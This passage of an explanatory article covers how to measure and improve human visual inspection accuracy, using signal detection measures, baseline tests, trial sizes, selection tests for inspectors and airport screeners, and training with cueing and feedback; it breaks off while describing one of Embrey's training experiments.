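# Improving human inspection accuracy: feedback, advance information, visual standards, checklists and selection tests

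## How inspection accuracy is measured and why defects are missed

In visual inspection, an inspector examines an item and decides whether it is good enough to accept. A defect is any feature that should lead someone to reject or correct the item. Factory inspectors look over machined parts, cloth, glass and film. Aircraft inspectors search fuselages for cracks and corrosion, airport screeners study X-ray images of bags, and radiologists study X-ray images of patients. Automatic measurement has replaced people on many production lines, but much inspection is still done by eye. More than 80 per cent of inspections on large transport aircraft are visual, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996).

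Inspectors miss some defects and reject some sound items. Since the early twentieth century, engineers and psychologists have studied the problem and tried many remedies: tests for choosing inspectors, training with immediate answers, feedback on daily work, advance warning of likely defects, samples showing the worst acceptable quality, and checklists. People who review software code, or the work of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), do a closely related job. Any claim that a remedy works depends on how accuracy was measured, because a careless measure can't distinguish an inspector who has become better at spotting defects from one who has only become more willing to reject items.

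### Search, then decision

Inspection has two main parts, search and decision. During the search, the inspector's eyes move over the item, stopping briefly and taking in a small area at each stop, until something looks odd or further looking no longer seems worthwhile. During the decision, the inspector examines the odd feature more closely and judges whether it is a defect, usually by comparing it with a standard. A search error is a miss that occurs because the inspector never looked at the defect or never noticed it. A decision error is a wrong judgement about something the inspector did notice, such as passing a real crack as a scratch or rejecting a sound part because of a scratch.

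Two rates measure inspection accuracy. The detection rate is the share of real defects that the inspector reports; the rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the inspector rejects. Because defective items are usually few, even a false alarm rate of 1 or 2 per cent can put more good items than bad ones in the reject bin.

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) puts the typical error rate at 20 to 30 per cent, with misses much more frequent than false alarms. The range comes from a 1975 chapter by Drury and J. G. Fox, "The imperfect inspector", so it is an old rule of thumb from industrial quality control. For very simple accept-or-reject tasks, the paper gives a minimum of about one error in a thousand. Results vary widely between studies. *Strategies for Improving Visual Inspection Performance* (Purswell and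 Hoag, 1974) cites one study in which inspectors found only 27 to 38 per cent of defects and another in which they found 32 to 65 per cent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites 1959 work by Garland in which experienced radiologists missed 30 per cent of the positive signs on chest films and saw disease in 2 per cent of the clear ones.

Rates like these do not show whether the search or the decision failed, but the FAA researchers found a way to tell. Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days in an Albuquerque hangar on ten inspection tasks. One task used riveted panels of aircraft skin with 117 visible cracks growing from beneath the rivet heads, all of known location and length. The researchers filmed what each inspector did at each rivet. They assumed that an inspector who paused and shifted the head or flashlight for another view had noticed something and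 begun to decide, and that one who moved straight on had noticed nothing. The method is coarse, since an inspector might notice a mark and dismiss it without a visible pause, and the researchers could not count repeated looks within one rivet.

All eleven inspectors with usable tapes searched poorly, noticing only 44 to 69 per cent of the cracks. They varied far more in their decisions about what to report. Some reported every crack they had noticed, and one reported just 44 per cent of them. The detection rate is roughly the product of the two figures, so inspectors can get the same score for different reasons. Inspector 1 noticed 69 per cent of the cracks and reported 73 per cent of those, for an overall rate of 51 per cent. Inspector 5 noticed 48 per cent and reported them all, for an overall rate of 48 per cent. Lessons in judging cracks could have helped Inspector 1 but not Inspector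 5, who needed to look in more places or look more carefully.

Researchers can use video to separate search from decision. They can also test each part on its own, as they did with expert and novice lens inspectors in *Quality control in the optical industry* (2023). Where neither is practical, a mathematical model can help separate them. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger applied a two-part model to the results of 416 airport screeners to work out whether computer training had changed their search or their decisions. According to See and colleagues, a model of this type tracked both detection and false alarms well across 11 sets of data, with correlations above 0.8 in all but one case.

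Inspectors miss some defects because their search is interrupted or ends early. FAA observers saw inspectors stop to mark and describe an obvious flaw and then forget where they had been. Some inspectors, having found something serious, stopped searching that area because they assumed that the repair would remove any other flaws nearby. Chance also causes misses. Wolfe et al. (2024) asked people to find a letter T among many Ls and showed them the same targets twice. If misses are random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates, and the misses mostly followed that pattern. An inspector with a random miss rate of 30 per cent would then miss only 9 per cent after two independent looks. Finding letters on a screen is very different from finding cracks in a fuselage, but Purswell and Hoag cite a factory-style experiment that also supports a second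 look. Single inspectors accepted 8.7, 15.9 and 9.7 per cent of defective items under three conditions, while pairs accepted none, none and 2.8 per cent. A second look produces more false alarms if either inspector can reject an item. But repeated looks by the same inspector will not catch a defect that the inspector does not know how to recognise.

Some misses do not fit neatly into either part. Fleck and Mitroff found that when targets are rare, people answer faster and miss more, often because they respond too quickly to a target they knew was there. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) divides inspection into four phases: taking in the evidence, deciding, naming the type of defect, and acting. These slips belong to the action phase, so giving inspectors a chance to correct their answers is a more promising remedy than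 further training in what defects look like, which would not help.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of judgement under uncertainty, is the standard way to separate an inspector's skill from their readiness to reject items. The inspector sees some evidence that each item is defective. There is more evidence for defective items on average, but the two groups overlap, so an acceptable item with a bad scratch can look worse than a defective one with a faint crack. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well an inspector tells defective items from acceptable ones. It equals the distance between the two groups' average evidence, in standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence an inspector needs before rejecting an item.

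Both follow from the two rates. Let H be the detection rate, F the false alarm rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where c is the criterion. A positive c means that the inspector leans towards accepting.

Suppose an inspector examines 1,000 items, 50 defective and 950 acceptable. At first the inspector catches 35 defects and raises 19 false alarms, the same rates as Garland's radiologists. After an intervention, the inspector catches 45 defects. Whether the inspector's skill has improved depends on how many false alarms the inspector now raises.

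| | Defects caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 35 (70%) | 19 (2%) | 0.52 + 2.05 ≈ 2.6 | 0.76 |
| After, readier to reject | 45 (90%) | 95 (10%) | 1.28 + 1.28 ≈ 2.6 | 0 |
| After, better at telling items apart | 45 (90%) | 19 (2%) | 1.28 + 2.05 ≈ 3.3 | 0.39 |

In the middle row the inspector has lowered the criterion and rejects anything doubtful, but has learned nothing about defects. A manager could probably get much the same result by telling the inspector, "If in doubt, throw it out." The inspector finds ten more defects but also rejects 76 more good items, or 7.6 for each extra defect. That may be well worth it for turbine blades and not for jam jars, but the choice depends on costs and requires no training. In the bottom row the inspector finds the same ten extra defects without rejecting any more good items.

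The detection rate alone therefore proves little. The share of all items judged correctly is no better, and it can even rank a worse inspector above a better one. The inspector in the top row judges 966 of 1,000 items correctly and the one in the middle row 900. Someone who accepted everything without looking would get 950 right, which is more than the inspector in the middle row.

Real inspectors differ in just this way. See (2015), in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, had 82 inspectors in the US nuclear weapons industry judge 140 parts. They rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80 per cent that See uses for comparison. They also rejected 35 per cent of the good ones. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.4, well below that of the imaginary inspector who catches only 70 per cent of defects. On the FAA rivet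 panels, Inspector 6 found 73 cracks and Inspector 7 found 69, which looks like a tie. Inspector 6, however, marked 40 rivets that had no crack, out of a possible 382, and Inspector 7 marked 2. (Inspectors often meant such a call as a request for an instrument check, so it would not always have led to a needless repair.)

According to Embrey, an inspector's criterion for rejecting an item depends on factors including how often they expect defects, the consequences of missing a defect or rejecting a good item, and social pressure. In his laboratory studies, people adjusted their criterion appropriately to a new defect rate between sessions if they received feedback, and to a change within a session if they were warned in advance. Many interventions that look like skill training may work partly or wholly by changing the criterion.

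The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence has the same spread for good and defective items, but Embrey found that a version of the theory with unequal spreads fitted his data on inspectors of nuclear-particle photographs. When the spreads differ, a shift in criterion alone slightly changes the calculated d′, so a change of 0.1 or 0.2 means little. d′ also combines search with decision, so an inspector who covers more of the surface will raise it without getting better at judging a crack.

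### The same result in different percentages

An increase from 35 to 45 defects caught out of 50 can be reported accurately in three ways. The detection rate rose by 20 percentage points, from 70 to 90 per cent. The number of defects missed fell by 67 per cent, from 15 to 5. The number of defects caught rose by 29 per cent.

The relative figures depend heavily on the starting point. When a strong inspector goes from 70 to 90 per cent detection, the defects found rise by 29 per cent and the misses fall by 67 per cent. When a weaker inspector goes from 30 to 50 per cent, also a gain of 20 points, the defects found rise by 67 per cent and the misses fall by 29 per cent. A training provider can therefore quote a 67 per cent improvement in both cases by using the fall in misses for strong inspectors and the rise in defects found for weaker ones.

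Careful researchers also fail to distinguish percentage points from relative change. In a side experiment with flashlights, the FAA team compared 12 qualified inspectors with 12 mechanics and other maintenance staff. The inspectors found 53 per cent of the cracked rivets and the others 44 per cent. The report describes this as "about 9 percent more flawed rivets", but the gap is 9 percentage points. In relative terms, the inspectors found 20 per cent more cracked rivets and missed 16 per cent fewer. It is safest to ask for the raw detection and false alarm rates, before and after, and calculate the change oneself.

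### The baseline test

Purswell and Hoag put measuring accuracy before trying to improve it, and they note that measurement sometimes shows the inspectors are already good enough. A baseline test needs items already known to be defective or sound, as established by a better method than the one under test. The FAA team used panels with cracks of known length. On a real Boeing 737, they checked 98 structural clips with eddy current, an electrical method that reveals cracks the eye can miss, and found 24 cracked. Some companies rely instead on the judgment of senior inspectors, which is cheaper, but a defect that senior inspectors also overlook never counts as a miss.

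Purswell and Hoag's own procedure tests inspectors during their normal work. The evaluators collect verified defective parts of the types that usually turn up at the station, along with verified good parts, and mark them in a way that the inspector cannot recognise. They feed these parts into the production line in random order, retrieve them after inspection, and score each verdict. The test includes good parts because an inspector who knew that it contained only bad ones could pass by rejecting everything with the slightest imperfection.

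The scoring lets the test stop early. In one example, the evaluators want to know whether an inspector accepts 80 per cent of good parts rather than 70, and rejects 90 per cent of defective ones rather than 80. For good parts, each correct verdict lowers a running total by 0.06 and each wrong verdict raises it by 0.18. The inspector passes on good parts when the total falls below −0.65 and fails when it rises above 0.90, so eleven correct verdicts in a row are enough to pass. Defective parts are scored in a similar way. The whole test uses about 96 parts on average, and roughly twice as many in a close case.

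One weakness of this test is its high defect rate. Purswell and Hoag recommend one test part for every two or three production parts, and in their example more than half of the test parts are defective. The inspector would see a defect in every five to seven items, far more often than on most production lines. Since people miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, the test may overstate their accuracy. Planting fewer defects each day, over more days, gives a more accurate figure.

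The test must also match the job. Among the airline inspectors, scores on the rivet panels did not correlate significantly with scores on the clips.

A baseline for one team shows where the team stands. To learn whether a remedy works, the organiser needs some further arrangements:

- A control group. Random assignment decides which inspectors receive the remedy, and the others take the same tests without it. Practice with the test, an easier batch of items or a new supervisor can all raise scores, and the control group's change is the measure of how much.
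- Acceptable items as well as defective ones in every test, with a count of false alarms for each inspector.
- Fresh items for the retest, because inspectors remember particular parts and pictures. Two sets of similar difficulty will do, with half of each group taking set A first and the other half set B. If the retest includes some defect types that the training left out, it also measures transfer, which is how much of the gain carries over to new defects.
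- A later test, weeks or months after the training, for retention: how much of the gain remains.

### How many judgements a trial needs

Small trials mostly measure luck. Suppose that a remedy raises detection from 70 to 80 per cent. The organiser wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (the power of the trial) while accepting the usual 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference that does not exist. The normal-curve values for those two choices are 0.84 and 1.96, and the standard formula gives the number of defect judgements for each group:

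n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

If the gap is half as large, 70 against 75 per cent, the number needed rises to about 1,250. False alarm rates need a separate calculation. About 135 judgements of good items in each group are enough to distinguish a false alarm rate of 2 per cent from one of 10 per cent, but distinguishing 2 per cent from 4 per cent takes more than 1,100.

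These figures treat every judgement as independent, but judgements by the same person are not, because a poor inspector tends to do badly on all of them. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of defects each inspector judges and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between inspectors. Inspectors in the FAA trial found between 22 and 77 of the 117 cracks, which gives a rough estimate for ρ of 0.08 to 0.1. With 30 defects per inspector and a ρ of 0.08, the multiplier is 3.3. Each group then needs about 960 judgements, from 32 inspectors instead of the 10 given by the simple formula. Recruiting more inspectors helps more than showing each inspector more defects.

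The FAA researchers made a similar point using the crack length at which each inspector reached 90 per cent detection. The median was about 0.26 inch, and a second group of 12 would have needed a median below 0.19 inch or above 0.35 inch to be distinguishable from the first, even at a lenient 90 per cent confidence level. Most inspection teams have fewer than 12 inspectors. Measuring each person's baseline helps, because the organiser can then compare changes in score, which removes steady differences between inspectors. A very small team may do better to pool its data with other sites or treat its own result as tentative.

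### Retraining only the worst inspectors

Managers often test all their inspectors, retrain the lowest scorers, test them again and find a gain. Some of that gain would have appeared without retraining because of regression to the mean. People who score very low on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, because bad luck contributed to their first scores.

The effect can be large. If every inspector truly finds 75 per cent of defects and each takes a baseline test with 20 defects, luck alone will spread the scores, and the worst quarter will average about 63 per cent. On a retest without any training, that group will average about 75 per cent, a gain of 12 points. Real inspectors differ in ability, which makes the false gain smaller but does not remove it. If true detection rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points around the same average, the worst quarter will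 score about 58 per cent at first and about 66 per cent on an untrained retest.

Comparing the retrained inspectors with the rest of the staff exaggerates the benefit of training even more, because the best scorers' results will fall for the same reason. The fair comparison is with equally low scorers whose training is postponed. If the organiser thinks it wrong to hold anyone back, a partial answer is to pick the low scorers on one test and measure their starting point on another. Selection doesn't bias this second score downwards, but a control group is still needed to allow for the effect of practice.

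### Finding the cause

When a baseline shows that performance is too low, Purswell and Hoag suggest looking for causes first in training and motivation. In their experience, many errors come from faulty training and retraining, and a common fault is that inspectors have no fixed example of a defective item to refer to. An inspector's idea of what counts as a defect also drifts over time, so Purswell and Hoag recommend regular retraining. They say little about motivation beyond advising that inspectors should know why their work matters to the product.

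If performance is still poor, the next thing to check is whether the inspector can sense the defect at all. Some companies give inspection jobs as a reward for good work on the production line, and Purswell and Hoag found that weak eyesight was a relatively frequent cause of poor inspection. In the experiments they draw on, lighting and the contrast between defect and background mattered most for inspecting items moving past on a conveyor. Performance peaked at a brightness of about 100 footlamberts and stayed within about 2 per cent of that peak between 75 and 115. It was close to its best once contrast reached 60 per cent. In simple tasks, half a second was enough time to view an item, but a quarter of a second was too little.

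Finally, accuracy declines over time. In Norman Mackworth's studies of sustained watching, from the 1940s, error rates over four successive half-hours were 15.7, 25.8, 26.8 and 28.0 per cent. Most of the decline in accuracy occurred within the first hour. Five-minute breaks every half-hour can prevent it, and inspectors need not rest during them, as long as they do something different. Purswell and Hoag calculated whether breaks would be worthwhile in a factory where detection was 85 per cent in the first half-hour and 60 per cent afterwards. Frequent breaks would take up 55 minutes of inspection time a day, yet an inspector could clear 16.2 lots per shift instead of 14.5, because less accurate inspection requires larger samples to give the same assurance. The advantage disappears if detection after the first half-hour stays above 71 per cent.

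Purswell and Hoag's order puts training first, which is odd because an eye test takes a few minutes and a training programme takes weeks. A manager can reasonably check eyesight and lighting on the same day as the baseline test, and compare scores from early and late in the shift. The order also doesn't separate search from decision, which matters when training is the remedy. According to the FAA report, the two need quite different techniques. It recommends that all the inspectors on the rivet task get help with searching, but only a few get help with deciding.

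Remedies for search errors direct the inspector's eyes. They include instruction in a systematic scanning route, advance information about where defects tend to lie, checklists and work cards that list the areas to cover, and process feedback on which areas the inspector skipped. Remedies for decision errors help inspectors judge what they see. They include reference samples that show the worst acceptable condition, practice on examples with immediate answers, and outcome feedback on whether each verdict was right. Information on how common defects are, or on the consequences of a miss, mainly affects the inspector's criterion. Selection tests suit cases in which a person cannot sense the defect, or cannot search well, even after training.

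A remedy for poor search can leave judgement unchanged, and vice versa. Peters, Stone and colleagues, in *Better Than Hit or Miss*, taught inspectors of metal castings to scan in regular rows. The inspectors then covered more of each surface but still had trouble telling acceptable surfaces from unacceptable ones. Some inspectors need help with both. Inspector 2 in the hangar trial noticed 49 per cent of the cracks and reported 44 per cent of those, for a detection rate of 20 per cent. Perfect judgement alone would have raised that rate to 49 per cent, and perfect search alone to 44 per cent.

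## Choosing inspectors with selection tests

Some inspectors find far more defects than others, and the FAA researchers found this even among experienced airline staff. According to Embrey, differences between individuals cause more of the variation in results than any other factor in nearly every study of inspectors. A short test that identified good inspectors before hiring would let a manager improve accuracy without changing the work. Psychologists have looked for such a test for about a century, with mostly disappointing results.

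### How to validate a test

Researchers validate a selection test by giving it to a group of people, measuring how well each person inspects, and calculating the correlation between test scores and inspection performance. The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in performance that the test accounts for, so a test with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25 per cent. When researchers combine several tests, they calculate a multiple correlation, R, using the weighting that best fits their data.

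How inspectors' performance is measured matters as much as the selection test. The best measure is a baseline test that counts both detections and false alarms. Many early researchers used supervisors' ratings instead. Sartain (1945) obtained a multiple correlation of 0.79 with such ratings in an aircraft factory, but Embrey cites the objection that supervisors probably reward earnestness and cooperation, and nobody knew how those qualities relate to finding defects. Rate of output is no better, because it doesn't measure accuracy. Henry Link found a correlation of 0.50 between munitions inspectors' rate of output and their performance on tests of card sorting, crossing out numbers and checking groups of numbers.

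A test also has to work on a second group of people. The weighting that best fits one group will partly reflect that group's quirks, so the researcher should fix the weighting and the pass mark, then apply both unchanged to new people. Few researchers in this field have done so. Link's *Employment Psychology* (1920) assumed that other inspection work at the plant, which differed only in the size and shape of the object, required almost identical abilities. Later results make that assumption look doubtful.

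### Vision tests and paper tests

Vision tests have predicted inspection performance fairly well in factories. Two studies in Embrey's review, from 1942 and 1956, found strong relationships between standard eye tests and inspection performance. Ordinary eye charts measure how well a person sees still detail, so Nelson and Barany (1969) devised a test with moving detail for conveyor work. Inspectors who judge colour also need a test for colour blindness. Age is a poor substitute for these tests. Of the studies Embrey reviewed, one found that accuracy rose with age, another that it rose until 34 and then fell, and another that age made no difference.

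Tests of mental ability have done less well. Wyatt and Langdon (1932) compared scores on four standard industrial tests with performance on eight inspection tasks and found no significant correlation. The first test designed for inspectors was the Harris Inspection Test of 1964, a short paper-and-pencil exercise. Its scores correlated significantly with performance on three of four electronics inspection tasks. Two years later, Harris and Chaney gave it to 26 inspectors of machined parts, along with several other tests, and found no significant correlation with their accuracy on sample parts. They obtained a multiple correlation of 0.75 by combining the two best tests, one on comparing numbers and one on industrial mathematics.

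That figure would almost certainly have been lower in a second group, because Harris and Chaney chose the two tests after seeing the results. If the set had contained ten useless tests, the best two would still have given a multiple correlation of nearly 0.5 by luck with only 26 people. The real figure was well above that, so the two tests probably did measure something useful, and inspectors of machined parts do have to compare measurements with a specification. Ten years later, Embrey could find no further validation of the Harris test.

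Embrey thought that researchers had failed because they chose ready-made tests without asking which abilities inspection needs. He proposed three abilities (picking out a shape hidden in a confusing background, resisting distraction, and shifting attention at will) and chose nine pencil-and-paper tests to measure them. In one, people searched for simple figures hidden in complex ones. In another, they did sums on a page scattered with irrelevant jokes and pictures. The participants were 17 people from his training experiments and 15 inspectors from Ilford, a maker of photographic film. That makes 32, though the thesis gives the total as 36. They also did a simulated inspection task twice, once with a steady defect rate and once with a changing one.

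With all nine tests included, the multiple correlations were high but none was statistically significant. After Embrey dropped the tests that contributed little, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 and all were significant. The hidden-figure tests were the most consistent predictors of sensitivity.

The second analysis is weaker than it looks. Nine tests unrelated to performance, given to 36 people, would produce a multiple correlation of about 0.5 on average, and dropping the worst performers before testing for significance makes a chance result more likely to appear significant. Embrey also used nine measures of performance in two sessions, which makes 162 pairings of a test with a measure, and about eight would look significant by chance. Better scores on the sums among the jokes went with better sensitivity in one session and worse sensitivity in the other. Embrey suggested that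 people who ignore distractions may also ignore signs that the defect rate has changed. That is possible, but a result that reverses between two sessions with the same people could easily be noise. He called his methods crude and the study exploratory, and said the next step was a large industrial trial.

### Simulated rivet inspection

*Test Scores for Mechanical Ability and Concentration Appear to Be Valid Predictors* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1996) describes two FAA-sponsored studies from the 1990s, a rare case of researchers checking a result on new people. Participants did a computer simulation of searching for hidden cracks with an eddy-current meter. They moved a cursor around each rivet and watched a needle, which jumped for cracks but also for scratches, corrosion or a careless touch of the rivet's edge. In the first study, by Shepherd, people who scored well on tests of mechanical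 aptitude and concentration inspected more accurately. Thackray repeated the study with 37 new participants aged 18 to 29, none trained in aircraft inspection, who each judged 600 rivets.

The mechanical aptitude test, which measures how well a person understands physical forces and mechanisms, predicted accuracy in both groups. So did parts of a standard intelligence test that involve concentration, although mental arithmetic was the better predictor in Thackray's group and remembering strings of digits was better in Shepherd's. The Matching Familiar Figures Test, a picture-matching test, predicted accuracy in Thackray's group but not in Shepherd's. That inconsistency matters because Peters and colleagues recommend the test for screening new casting inspectors. In their work with people from the metalcasting industry, those who matched pictures quickly and correctly also made better decisions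 on a computerised inspection task.

In both studies, people who said they would like inspection work did no better at it than those who said they would not. Men scored higher than women on the mechanical test in both groups but did not inspect more accurately. An employer who set a single pass mark on that test would turn away more women than men, even though the women were just as good at the job.

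The bulletin reports that the main relationship was statistically significant but does not give the size of the correlation. In a group of 37, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough to reach significance on the usual test. Thackray chose people without experience partly because they would vary more, and a varied group tends to produce a higher correlation than an employer would find among its own applicants. The researchers also did not check whether high scorers found more real cracks on the job.

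### Airport screeners

Studies of airport security have larger samples. See's co-author Ann Speed, of Sandia National Laboratories, describes seven studies with more than 1,000 US screeners at ten airports. Her team built software that copied the look and controls of the checkpoint X-ray machine and ran it at the checkpoints, amid the usual noise and bustle. The differences between individual screeners were wide, often far larger than the effect of any change the researchers made to the task.

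The team therefore looked for tests that would explain the differences. They tried laboratory search tasks with letters, mental rotation of shapes, a general intelligence test based on visual puzzles, eye tests, and the hidden-figure test that had done best for Embrey. They also looked at age and gender. Speed reports that no test or group of tests explained more than 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy (a correlation of 0.2) "in any reasonable sample size". The earlier high figures came from a few dozen people, which fits her qualification about sample size.

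Swiss researchers report a better result with the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, which they designed for applicants who have never seen an X-ray image of a bag (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006, *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening*). Applicants see 256 black-and-white images for four seconds each, and half of the images contain a gun or a knife. The images vary in how cluttered the bag is, how much other objects cover the weapon, and whether the weapon is turned to an unfamiliar angle. Because everyone knows what guns and knives look like, the test depends more on visual ability than on knowledge of prohibited items.

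For 86 working screeners, test scores correlated at 0.41 with their detection of fictional weapons that the X-ray machine projected into images of real bags over 17 months. The scores therefore accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in detection, four times Speed's ceiling. With so few screeners, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.22 and 0.57, but even 0.22 corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation, slightly above her ceiling.

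The same paper compares 101 screeners hired using the test with 453 hired without it. About a year after joining, those hired using the test did much better on a separate test of prohibited items. This is weaker evidence, because they were also younger and less experienced, averaging 35 years of age and one year of experience, compared with 49 years of age and nearly ten years of experience for the others. Hiring method accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation in scores before adjustment for age and experience, and 7 per cent after it. The adjustment is unreliable because the experience of the two groups barely overlaps, and changes in recruitment or training over the years could explain the remaining difference.

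In a data sheet, CASRA (2019) reports a 20 per cent gain in detection performance among screeners selected with its test. The gain is measured on an index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement, so it does not mean that these screeners found 20 per cent more weapons. CASRA sells the test and so has an interest in the result. An independent trial with applicants would be more useful than another comparison of existing staff.

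### Why a sample of the work may predict better

A test of general ability measures only part of what inspection requires. A work-sample test, in which applicants do a short piece of the job or something similar, uses eyesight, search, judgement and patience together, in roughly the proportions the job requires. The Swiss figures fit this idea. The test of prohibited items, which resembles the real task more closely than the test for applicants, had a correlation of 0.54 with performance at work, compared with 0.41 for the applicant test. But newcomers lack the knowledge it requires, so an employer can use such a test at the end of training instead. Britain has done this since 2003 with QinetiQ's *National X-Ray Competency Test*, which screeners must pass before they work at a checkpoint.

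These findings don't prove that work samples are better, because Speed's tests and the Swiss test involved different screeners and different measures of accuracy, and no one in these studies gave both kinds of test to the same applicants. A work sample can also be too narrow. The Harris test worked for electronics but failed for machined parts, and in the FAA hangar, inspectors' scores on rivets were unrelated to their scores on structural clips. A firm that inspects several kinds of product may need a sample of each.

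### What a weak test is worth

The gain from a test depends on its correlation with performance, how selective the employer can be, and how much inspectors differ. If the employer hires the half of applicants who score highest, the people hired score on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on the test. With a correlation of 0.2, they will on average inspect 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 standard deviations better than people hired at random. If detection rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gain is 1.6 points, for example from 75 to 76.6 per cent.

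| Correlation with detection | Variation explained | Gain, hiring the top half | Gain, hiring the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Speed's ceiling) | 4% | 1.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.41 (X-Ray Object Recognition Test) | 17% | 3.3 points | 7.2 points |
| 0.75 (Harris and Chaney's best pair) | 56% | 6.0 points | 13.2 points |

The value of a 1.6-point gain in detection depends on how many defects an inspector encounters. Someone who encounters 500 a year and stays for five years will catch about 40 more. A half-hour test could easily pay for itself at an airport or a busy factory with plenty of applicants, but it would not help a team of eight that hires one person every other year and usually has to take whoever applies. An eye test is cheap enough to be worth giving in either case.

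### How a test goes wrong

Small samples are the most common problem. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, a researcher needs about 194 people, and few employers have that many inspectors. Trying many tests makes the problem worse, because an employer who tries ten useless tests has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that looks significant.

Other errors make a good test look poor. One is measuring performance imprecisely. If each inspector's detection rate comes from just 20 defects, luck causes about half of the differences between inspectors, and a test with a true correlation of 0.4 will show only about 0.29. Another is studying people with a narrow range of ability. If everyone in the study has already passed a similar test, their abilities differ less and the correlation falls. A test with a correlation of 0.4 among all applicants will show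 about 0.25 among the half who got the job. An early study found a correlation of 0.72 between a hidden-figure test and spotting buildings in aerial photographs, but a later study with aircrew found no significant relationship. Embrey suggested that aircrew were already highly selected for that ability.

The screeners in Speed's studies already had the job, so her 4 per cent may understate how well some of the tests would work on applicants. An employer can avoid this problem by giving the test to every applicant for a period, hiring without looking at the scores, and comparing the scores with the hires' measured detection a year later.

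## Training inspectors with cues and immediate answers

Most managers have to improve the inspectors they already have. The usual training method is to put a newcomer beside an experienced colleague. Researchers working for the FAA visited airlines in the early 1990s and found that most airlines taught facts in the classroom and left the skill of inspecting to on-the-job training. One airline certified new inspectors after 16 hours of orientation over two days and 40 hours on the job.

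Trainees who learn on the job see few defects, and usually nobody points out the ones they miss. At a defect rate of 1 per cent, someone who inspects 200 items a day sees about two defects. In off-the-job training, the trainee practises on items whose true condition the instructor already knows, and can see more defects in an afternoon than in a month on the line. The instructor can use this knowledge to give cues or feedback. In cueing, the instructor tells the trainee that an item has a defect, or marks the defect, before the trainee responds. In outcome feedback, the trainee judges the item first and then immediately finds out whether the judgement was right.

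### Building the training

A programme of this kind has six steps:

1. Collect and classify the items. The set needs several examples of each defect, from obvious to borderline, and plenty of acceptable items. Some of the acceptable ones should have harmless marks, because trainees must learn to ignore those too. The instructor must know each item's true condition, as in a baseline test.
2. Put about a third of the items aside for testing, and never use them for practice.
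3. Decide how to use the answers: cueing, feedback, or a few cued examples followed by feedback.
4. Begin with clear examples of one type of defect. Add borderline examples and other types later, and finally mix them all.
5. Fade the help. The trainee might get an answer after every item at first, then after every ten items, then only at the end of a session.
6. Test the trainee without help on the items put aside, and count false alarms as well as detections.

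The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

### Cueing or feedback

Embrey compared cueing with feedback using a task from the Ilford film factory. Inspectors there watched projected film for "insensitive spots", tiny points of light where the coating had not stuck to the base. He cut real examples out of film, mounted them as slides, and showed each slide for about a fifteenth of a second, close to the speed of the real job. Twenty-one students first judged 500 slides, one in five of them defective. They pressed one of six buttons to show how sure they were, and won or lost up to three points on each slide.

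The students then trained on 100 slides. For one group, a computer typed a message before each slide saying whether it would be defective. For a second group, it typed a message after each response, for example that the student had just missed a defect. A control group had no help. The next day, all three groups judged another 500 slides.

Neither cueing nor feedback improved sensitivity, but training changed the criterion. One slide in five was defective and equal points were at stake for both kinds of error, so the highest-scoring policy was to reject a slide only if its appearance was at least four times as likely for a defective slide as for a good one (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4). The students at first rejected too readily, and training moved them closer to this policy. Cueing shifted the criterion more than feedback did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

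The experiment was too small to be conclusive. The 100 training slides included only about 20 defects, and with seven students per group, the experiment would probably have detected only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or larger.

A later set of three laboratory experiments imitated the inspection of razor blades at a factory in Algeria. In the first experiment, trainees who received feedback alone kept a stable detection rate after the experimenter removed all help, while cueing, with or without feedback, did not prove effective. The feedback group raised more false alarms than the cued groups during training, but its false alarms fell to a low level in the later test without help. A greater readiness to reject blades would not produce that pattern on its own.

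One plausible explanation is that cued trainees never have to judge the item themselves, because the cue gives them the answer. Trainees who get feedback practise the whole judgement and then correct it. However, complete beginners can only guess at first, and in a task like Embrey's the slide is gone by the time the answer arrives. A few cued examples at the start therefore make sense, but the razor-blade result is a reason not to rely on them for long.

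The second razor-blade experiment compared full feedback with partial feedback that didn't tell trainees which defects they had missed. Trainees with full feedback found more defects and raised fewer false alarms. Inspectors on a real production line tend to get partial feedback. Someone may return a good part that an inspector rejected, but the missed defects have gone to the customer. An instructor using items already classified as good or defective can report every miss, which is harder to do during regular work.

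### Fading the help

Trainees can become dependent on training aids. In the razor-blade work, performance improved during training but declined in sessions without aids, and the experimenter suspected that dependence was the reason. Embrey studied this problem in his next experiment, partly because an earlier US Navy study by Abrams and Cook had found that trainees kept their skills better if feedback tapered off.

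This time 20 students judged 500 slides in each of six sessions, spread over three days. They took two tests, then two training sessions, then two more tests. The defect rate stayed at 20 per cent in one test of each pair and moved between 10 and 40 per cent from one block of 100 slides to the next in the other. Embrey replaced the typed messages with coloured lights, because the messages had slowed the work and irritated the students.

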